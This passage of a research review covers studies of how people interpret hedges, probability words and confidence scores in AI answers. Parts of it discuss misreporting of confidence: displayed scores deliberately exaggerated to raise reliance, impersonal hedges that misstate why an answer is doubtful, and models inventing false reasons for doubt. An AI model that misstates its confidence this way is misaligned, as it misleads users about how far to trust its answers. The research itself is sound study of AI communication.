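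A phrase's direction can also change decisions. According to Wintle and colleagues' summary of *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999), almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain". A control group had assigned the two phrases the same probabilities.

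Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), found a similar contrast in the IPCC's vocabulary. In one of their eight experiments, 481 people in the UK read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility".

| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability people inferred | 24% | 19% |
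| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to a sea-level rise outside the range of the climate models | 60% | 11% |

People took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", yet almost all of them explained it by giving reasons why the event might not happen. Many also took "unlikely" as a sign that scientists disagreed. The researchers suggest this is because people in conversation often use negative phrases to contradict someone who sounds too sure.

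Numbers can also direct attention toward an event happening. In another of these experiments, with 802 people, "a 10–33% probability" did this, just as "a small probability" did. The four wordings in that experiment caused about the same level of concern, but in a later experiment on temperature forecasts, people were more concerned after reading the positive wording. The evidence that wording affects what people think about is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects how worried they are.

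Whether an uncertain medical answer is worded negatively or positively could matter most when a serious condition has a low probability. "This is unlikely to be melanoma" and "There is a small chance that this is melanoma" could both describe a 10% risk, but the second gives a clearer reason to see a doctor. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which people were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability". A common hedge such as "I'm not sure, but this may be ringworm" mixes the two, since "not sure" points away from ringworm and "may be" towards it.

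The official scales also fail for quantities such as how long an illness will last. Teigen describes a study in which people saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted, then completed the sentence "The battery can last … hours". They tended to pick extreme, very improbable values. In a study of road-building costs, by contrast, 79% of people called a band in the middle of the forecast "likely" although it had only a 16% chance of containing the true cost. Few people said the same of equally probable bands at either end. Someone who reads that a rash "can last six weeks" or is "likely to last ten to twelve days" may therefore infer a different probability from the one a scale would assign.

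### Whether uncertain advice costs credibility

People tend to prefer confident advisers, which seems to give developers a commercial reason to leave out hedges. But an adviser can sound unsure in different ways. "I'm not sure, but the home team will win" describes the adviser's state of mind, while "The home team has a 60% chance of winning" describes the event. An adviser can give that 60% estimate with complete confidence.

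*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants predicted uncertain events, such as sports results, after getting advice. They rated the advice in nine of the studies and chose between advisers in the other two.

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that advisers who began with "I am not sure" got clearly lower ratings than those who sounded confident. But participants did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one outcome "more likely" than another. The exception was "probably", which lowered ratings when the adviser otherwise seemed confident. Vagueness alone doesn't explain this, since "more likely" is also vague. When participants chose between advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included some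 uncertainty.

Both claims about credibility therefore have support. People find advisers less credible when they say they are unsure, but generally not when they describe the event itself as uncertain. If the same holds for chatbots, "I'm not sure, but this may be ringworm" would make a chatbot seem less credible than "There is about a 60% chance that this is ringworm", though both express the same doubt.

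People may be more willing to follow advice that comes with a range. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own numerical forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true figure), although not all of these differences were statistically significant.

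Saying that a claim is certain can also make it less believable. Teigen reports that people found "Jack has two cars" more believable than the same statement with an assurance that it was certain. The assurance may suggest that somebody has questioned the claim, or that it is an estimate rather than a known fact.

The football example differs from most questions people ask a chatbot. Nobody knows the result of a match in advance, so a probability can sound like expertise. But a laboratory test could settle whether a skin patch is ringworm, so a person might take "60%" as a sign that the chatbot lacks knowledge a specialist would have.

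### Uncertain facts and weather forecasts

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people. The experiments used published statistics on topics such as immigration and global warming, where a true figure exists even if nobody has measured it exactly. Some participants saw only a figure, while others saw it with a numerical range or a statement in words that it was uncertain.

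People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a range or in words, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from the verbal statements, possibly because they did not indicate how large the uncertainty was. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, no change in trust was statistically significant. People's political views affected how far they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

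Weather research has also tested decisions. In three experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay to salt the roads overnight or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the lowest temperature. Some also saw how uncertain the forecast was, and some saw advice on whether to salt.

A temperature forecast alone is a poor guide to this decision. As with the doctor deciding whether to treat an infection, the best choice depends on the probability and on how bad each error would be. A forecast slightly above freezing doesn't show whether the chance of ice is 5% or 40%.

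Participants who saw the uncertainty estimate made better decisions overall. They salted more often when it was needed and less often when it was not, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results. This supports giving an answer and a probability together. However, the task had clear costs, and people have long experience with weather forecasts but not with an AI's confidence scores.

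### How confident AI wording sounds in different languages

In Budescu's survey, printing numerical ranges beside the probability words also made people's interpretations more similar across the 17 languages. Participants all read the same IPCC sentences in translation, but a chatbot writes its own hedges in each language, and these may differ in strength.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested how people interpret an AI's expressions of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, phrase answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of confidence, then selected 80 phrasings in each language. Seven to ten native speakers of each language estimated the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to assign to its answer being correct.

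Even for a single phrase, people usually had a wide range in mind. The average gap between the lowest and highest figures was 22 percentage points in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. The position of the range also varied by language, averaging 34% to 60% in Japanese, 39% to 61% in English and 47% to 69% in Italian across all 80 phrasings.

Speakers of different languages differed most in how they read the least and most confident phrases. Language accounted for about 39% of the variation in readings of the least confident phrases and 36% for the most confident ones, but only 14% for moderate ones (measured by epsilon squared). Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrases higher probabilities than other speakers did, while Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most confident phrases.

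It isn't clear how much of this comes from the readers and how much from the phrases. GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language, so its "low confidence" phrases in Italian may have been stronger than its Japanese ones. There were also so few raters that a few unusual ones could have shifted the results. But the study may understate how much readers differ, because the researchers excluded 6 of their 70 raters for giving very high figures to unsure phrases or very low ones to confident phrases. That would remove careless raters, but also anyone who really read the phrases that way.

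For about 11% of the phrases, the raters split into groups whose ranges did not overlap. The rate was 25% in Japanese and 1% in Mandarin. Some of these splits involved only one unusual rater, but several of the Japanese ones involved two or more. One such phrase was a double hedge meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be a", which some Japanese speakers took as almost no confidence and others as low to moderate confidence. English speakers split in a similar way over "There's a chance this is correct".

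Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, the models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French. A developer who tests hedges only in English could therefore overestimate how well they match the model's accuracy in other languages and how well people elsewhere understand them.

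## Hedging phrases in AI answers

In most research on probability words, researchers asked people what a phrase meant to them. Researchers studying AI answers have also measured whether a hedge leads people to accept, check or reject an answer.

### An experiment with medical questions

Kim and colleagues gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. Of these, 290 also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine called "AI System A". The researchers took the answers, including links to sources, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. They chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

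One group saw plain answers, and another had no AI. In the other two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same in all three AI groups. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue about whether the answer was wrong.

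| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accepted right AI answers | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accepted wrong AI answers | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
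| Searched the web themselves | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

(For people without AI, "accepted" means that they reached the same answer on their own. The figures are estimates from statistical models, so the rows don't add up exactly.)

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and lowered both agreement with the AI and confidence in its answers. All three changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but none was significant.

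People who saw first-person hedges accepted 15 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and no fewer of the right ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by the signal detection statistic *d′*, rose from about 0.8 to 1.2. However, the researchers had not planned to split the results this way.

People without AI did best, partly because the AI was wrong half the time. They were also faster, taking 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for those who saw plain answers. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, plain answers would be better than no AI once more than about 75% of them were right. With first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 58%.

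### How random hedges improved accuracy

The hedges were random, so participants must have spotted the errors in some other way, such as by following the links, searching the web or reading the explanation more closely. The next table compares the hedged and unhedged answers that the same people saw.

| | Unhedged answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group: accepted right answers | 92% | 89% |
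| First-person group: accepted wrong answers | 56% | 48% |
| First-person group: searched the web | 23% | 34% |
| Impersonal group: accepted right answers | 95% | 83% |
| Impersonal group: accepted wrong answers | 67% | 52% |
| Impersonal group: searched the web | 19% | 27% |

At the level of individual answers, the hedges mostly made people more cautious: they were less likely to accept a hedged answer, whether it was right or wrong. In both groups, people's accuracy on hedged answers was within about two points of their accuracy on unhedged ones.

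The improvement in the first-person group came partly from answers without a hedge. That group accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw only plain answers. Repeated first-person hedges may therefore have made people more careful with the whole system, while impersonal hedges seem to have had no such effect. The researchers did not test these differences, which could be partly due to chance.

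Some direct evidence suggests that hedges prompt extra checking. People in the first-person group searched the web significantly more often when the answer had a hedge than when it didn't, but the difference in searches between this group and the plain group (27% and 19%) was not significant. When Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people in the two hedged groups about their experience, 13 mentioned that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search, and 11 that it had prompted them to follow the links.

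Checking was harder in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, where most participants could judge a move only from the AI's own message. Hedges significantly reduced acceptance of wrong moves only when the researchers had placed them on those moves, and that effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). A poorly targeted hedge may therefore be useful mainly when people can easily check the answer.

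The medical experiment lasted only about 20 minutes. Over months of use, people might learn that random hedges carry no information about a particular answer and stop responding to them.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Although only the first-person group differed significantly from the plain group, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement, confidence or accuracy.

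On individual answers, the impersonal hedge significantly lowered agreement with the AI, from 85% to 71%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 80% to 73%, which was not a significant drop. An impersonal hedge may therefore work at least as well as a first-person one for warning people about a single answer.

People were significantly less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person than when it hedged impersonally. On a five-point scale, their willingness averaged 2.9 with first-person hedges, 3.3 with plain answers and 3.4 with impersonal hedges. Ratings of the system's competence and honesty barely changed. Research on human advisers has similarly found that they lose credibility when they say "I am not sure", but usually not when they describe the event as uncertain.

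*"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017) explains the difference by whether the uncertainty seems to come from the speaker's lack of knowledge or from the world itself. Participants in the medical experiment read the hedges in a similar way. About 21% of the first-person group put the uncertainty down to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52%, compared with 41%).

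The impersonal hedge benefits developers because it doesn't discourage people from using the product, but it could mislead users about the cause of the doubt. If the medical evidence is clear and the model just can't answer reliably, "It's not clear" is false, and a person who believes it may see no point in asking a doctor.

### Wording matched to the model's confidence

Real systems can do better than random hedges if they base the wording on the model's confidence. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, people who read ordinary explanations were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's internal probabilities were. To estimate how much confidence-based wording would help, the researchers showed 179 other people answers with different wording and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

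The responses varied in certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and in length. The longest explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest responses had about nine and gave no reasons. People's confidence rose with the stated certainty for all three models. It also rose with length, so a long explanation may cancel part of a hedge's effect by making a doubtful answer seem well supported.

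The researchers chose each answer's wording at random, then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of answers with "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and of answers with "I am sure" when it was above 75%.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
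| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC: model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Matched wording, using just three short phrases, closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in discrimination. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on these same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC across all the cutoffs they tried was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

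In UC Irvine's account of the research (2025), Steyvers says that users' judgments can improve when the wording reflects the model's confidence. But no participant used a system that worked this way. Someone who did might learn to rely on the phrases more, or might be badly misled when the model was confidently wrong.

Matched wording helped participants judge the AI's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to correct them.

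In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could look things up, and the questions were yes-or-no, so rejecting a wrong answer left them with the right one. Hedges therefore seem to improve decisions only when people have a better alternative to the AI's answer, such as their own knowledge or a source they can check.

A model told to sound unsure may also invent reasons for doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the prompt told it to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Adding a fixed phrase to the original answer would avoid this.

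### Plain answers and context

People often treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a quiz about little-known capital cities. Participants saw only the opening of each AI answer, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. When the opening expressed certainty, they relied on it nearly 90% of the time, and they relied on plain openings such as "The answer is…" about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

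These rates probably exaggerate the effect of hedges in ordinary use. The researchers hid the answers, so participants had nothing else to go on, and looking up an answer took no effort. The study also had only 25 participants. Still, the result for plain answers matters because models leave most of their wrong answers unhedged.

Zhou and colleagues then had new participants play 50 rounds in which they saw the full answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. In one version, the AI expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, but its wording was reliable after that. Participants in this version still scored lower in the later rounds than those whose AI had been reliable throughout. A few early confident errors may make people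 slow to trust wording that has become reliable.

The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. In *REL-A.I*, a follow-up study, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had each participant deal with several AI agents. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's…", when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They seem to have judged the phrase partly by comparing it with the agent's other answers. Participants also relied on the AI about 10% more for questions involving calculation than for subjects such as law.

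A developer therefore can't assume that a phrase will always produce the same level of reliance, even among readers who agree on what it means. If an update makes a model sound more confident overall, "I believe" may start to discourage people from relying on answers they would previously have accepted.

### Preference for plain advice

In 2025, Xu, Song and Lee reported an experiment in which 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from an AI that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty seemed to lead to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the AI was accurate or not.

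But the medium version was advice in plain text. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises the result as higher satisfaction with plain advice than with advice that had added hedges or "boosters" (words that make it sound more certain). On that reading, the study supports leaving out both kinds of wording rather than hedging moderately.

Trust and satisfaction ratings measure only which advice people preferred, and the overall performance score doesn't separate responses to good and bad suggestions. If hedges had helped people reject bad suggestions, the heavily hedged version should have had an advantage when the AI was inaccurate, but it didn't. This may be because each person saw only one level of uncertainty, so they couldn't tell from the wording which suggestions to doubt.

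A smaller study of the same game, a student thesis by van Schelven at Leiden University, also found that people preferred neutral wording. Participants played with three AI agents that gave similar hints but made optimistic, neutral or pessimistic comments. They consistently ranked the neutral agent as the most useful and the pessimistic one as the least useful.

These preferences, like the dislike of abstentions, could carry over into training. Developers train models on datasets of people's choices between answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined such datasets and found that the raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

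### Apparent humility and conversational tone

A first-person hedge might also make a wrong answer more persuasive, because people may see an AI that admits uncertainty as humble and self-aware, and trust it more. Nguyen and Do suggest this explanation in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a small experiment in which hedging did not help.

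In one study, Vietnamese university students answered a reading question with four options. The AI recommended the same wrong option to everyone, either assertively or with phrases such as "perhaps" and "not fully certain". Of the 49 students who read the assertive answer, 45% chose the right option and 35% chose the AI's. Of the 30 who read the hesitant answer, 30% chose the right option and 40% chose the AI's. Neither difference was significant.

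With groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from a 17-point fall in acceptance of the AI's answer to a 27-point rise. That range includes a fall as large as the one Kim and colleagues found. The four-option format also made it harder for a hedge to improve accuracy, because a student who rejected the AI's answer still had to choose among three others. The experiment did not replicate the gain in accuracy, but it is only weak evidence that hedges backfire.

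The medical experiment fits better with the idea that first-person hedges prompt people to think again than with the idea that they signal humility. People accepted fewer of the hedged answers and were less willing to use the system, whereas a sign of humility should have made them trust it more and accept more of those answers. They also didn't rate the system as more humanlike. Just over half of the people who saw hedges thought the AI had been unable to answer properly, for example because its sources conflicted. Only a few saw the hedges as an attempt to appear thoughtful or protect its credibility.

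Hedging some answers could make a system's unhedged answers more persuasive, as may have happened in the puzzle experiment. In the medical experiment, however, hedges did not make either group more likely to accept unhedged wrong answers.

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" sounds conversational, and a conversational tone can itself raise trust. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports a Penn State experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to try what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information in a style that was either more or less conversational. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

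People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think the tone weakened people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition and judgment. The experiment measured how credible people found the information, not whether they would have acted on it. Because all the information was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone also makes true information more credible.

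In the follow-up quiz study by Zhou and colleagues, greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made an agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2% on average. Differences in how competent the agent seemed were correlated with differences in reliance of up to 30%, but this doesn't show that seeming competent caused people to rely on it more.

The Penn State researchers did not vary hedging, so they can't say whether the conversational sound of a first-person hedge offsets its warning. They did test other warnings: some participants saw a small icon indicating that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the information before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. Those who did may already have been more sceptical,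 but the result is consistent with the medical experiment, in which people seem to have benefited from hedges by checking the answers.

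## Confidence scores and labels, and whether people learn to use them

A confidence score is less vague than a word such as "likely", and a developer can attach one to every answer without rewriting it. In experiments, people respond to scores, but their decisions often don't improve.

### More reliance on confident advice, but no gain in accuracy

In an early test, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), IBM researchers asked 72 people to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice records, each person judged 40 more, first making their own guess and then choosing between it and the AI's. Half also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

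People who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when the score was above 80%, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60%. People who didn't see scores switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The scores had the same effect on people who had to hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer.

But their final accuracy did not improve. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and they tended to find the same records hard. When the AI was confident, participants usually agreed with it already, so it had few wrong guesses to correct. When it was unsure, they were unsure too, and their own guesses were on average slightly worse than the AI's. They could tell from a low score that an answer might be wrong, but they had no better answer to replace it with. People had similar trouble with the wildlife photos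 that an AI was unsure about.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores would help more if the person and the AI knew different things. They tried to create this difference by hiding marital status, the most useful fact, from one version of the AI. But that version was almost as accurate as the full one (83% and 84% in separate tests), so the extra fact gave people little advantage. Each of the eight versions of the experiment had only nine participants, so the study could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy.

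Confidence scores don't always have a clear effect on reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

### What people think a percentage means

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight US chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, before running their large experiment. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

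How people read "85%" affects their behaviour, because someone who takes it to mean a 15% chance of error has more reason to check an important answer than someone who takes it to mean "already checked".

In the experiment, each of the 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. (The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.) It came with one of six indicators:

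- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a remark that plant experts agree

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large.

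| | Before learning the truth | After learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: largest significant gap between two indicators | 0.16 | None significant |
| Trust: right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Overall impression: largest significant gap between two indicators | 0.20 | None significant |
| Overall impression: right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.12 | 2.40 |

Before people learned the truth, confidence labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. None of the indicators led to significantly more or less trust than showing no indicator.

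These averages are a poor measure of whether people used the confidence information, because each confidence indicator was "high" for some participants and "low" for others. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference did not depend significantly on the form of the indicator. Even with a low-confidence warning, the average rating was well above the midpoint, so most people did not take the warning to mean that the answer was probably wrong.

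People trusted the medical answer less than the gardening one (*d* = 0.25) and the mathematical one (*d* = 0.15), whatever indicator they saw, and they still trusted it less after learning the truth. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators may also have less effect on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high versus low confidence. They also used only one question per topic, and the medical answer ended with advice to consult a professional, which could have lowered trust by itself.

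Unsurprisingly, the indicators stopped mattering once people knew whether the answer was right. Trust fell slightly more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence, perhaps partly because high confidence had raised their expectations. The researchers conclude that developers should err on the side of caution.

The experiment measured perceptions rather than decisions. Someone who rated a dubious dose at 3.6 out of 5 might still have looked it up before taking the drug. Each person also saw only one answer, so nobody could learn from experience how reliable the indicator was.

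### Learning from feedback

Poelitz and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people thought its answers were right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. People might therefore learn to correct for confidence scores that are too high or too low.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people could learn to use an AI's confidence scores. In each of 50 rounds, a person watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI picked as more common and its confidence score, judged whether the AI was right, and immediately found out. The two colours were equally common, so people could do better than chance only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one of four kinds of score.

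| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy of people's judgments, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people judged the overconfident and underconfident AIs about as well as the standard one. They had also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more or less trusting. With overconfident scores, for example, they accepted 62% of wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of wrong answers and 92% of right ones. People can therefore learn to use overconfident scores if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well.

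Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance that the person thinks the AI is right, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The logarithms turn probabilities into log-odds, which are 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70% and about 2.2 at 90%. The number *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is their sensitivity to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 believes every score exactly as given, someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* trusts the AI less when it is more confident. On average, people started with a *b* of about 0.6, so they took a score of 50% to mean the AI was about 65% likely to be right.

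After each round, the person compares *v* with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

new *b* = *b* + α*_b_* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + α*_w_* × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

The learning rates α*_b_* and α*_w_* determine how much one surprise changes the person's beliefs. They can differ between rounds where the AI is right and rounds where it is wrong.

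Suppose a person with *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.6 sees the overconfident AI give an answer with 70% confidence. The right-hand side of the formula is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.11, so the person thinks the AI is 75% likely to be right. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the error in the person's estimate is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. The estimated learning rates for this case are 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. Baseline trust falls to 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.25, and sensitivity falls only to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.57. The next time the AI states 70% confidence, the person will think it is 68% likely to be right.

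By the last round, average baseline trust was −1.9 for the overconfident AI and 2.5 for the underconfident one. Participants would therefore have taken a confidence score of 50% to mean a 13% chance that the overconfident AI was right and a 92% chance that the underconfident one was.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Their average sensitivity was close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the scores but not to interpret them in reverse.

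The immediate feedback probably made a large difference. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and someone who asks a chatbot a question may never find out. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than real scores do. An ideal judge would have been right 97% of the time, and the AUROC works out at more than 0.99, compared with the usual 0.70 to 0.85 for language models. With weaker scores, a person would need many more rounds to notice a pattern. Participants also had no view of their own about the dots to weigh against the AI's.

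Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that most participants who got no feedback didn't notice when an AI's confidence was too low or too high. They asked 126 people to identify US cities from photos with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos without feedback, only 29% of the people using the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 26% of those using the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. On 30 further photos, people followed the underconfident AI too little and the overconfident one too much. Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points in the underconfident group and 7.2 points in the overconfident group, compared with 11.9 points in the well-calibrated group.

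In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants at the start whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on the practice photos. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but the gains in accuracy were still only 7.0 and 8.0 points. People now trusted both the AI's answers and its scores less, though the answers were as accurate as before. With the overconfident AI, they accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

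Warning people that confidence scores tend to be too high therefore does not replace experience with the scores. Ten rounds of feedback may have been too few for people to learn how much to adjust each score, and they got no further feedback on the 30 photos that counted.

### Deliberately exaggerated scores

If people misread calibrated scores and rarely get feedback, a developer could adjust the scores to suit how people react. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did this by making an AI look more confident than it was. They first collected thousands of responses to advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI. After seeing it, people changed their response at all only about half the time.

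The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find the scores that should lead to the best final answers. If *L* is the log-odds of the AI's real confidence in its answer, the displayed confidence is

1/(1 + *e*^−(α*L* + β)),

where α and β are chosen to suit people's reactions. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a real confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. No displayed score can be below 73%.

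In a new experiment with 50 people per task, half saw the real confidence scores and half saw the exaggerated ones. Exaggerating the scores improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with 100 people in the UK, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the US and UK data were combined (*p* = 0.009).

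This method keeps the scores in the same order, so they are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gain comes mainly from making people follow the AI more. That helps when people are too reluctant to take advice from an AI that is better than they are, as they were here. On paintings, they were right 64% of the time before seeing the advice, while the AI was right 90% of the time. The researchers' simulations predicted a gain of 3.1 points if the AI was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 points if it was right 75% of the time. If the AI were less accurate than its users, exaggerating the scores could well do harm.

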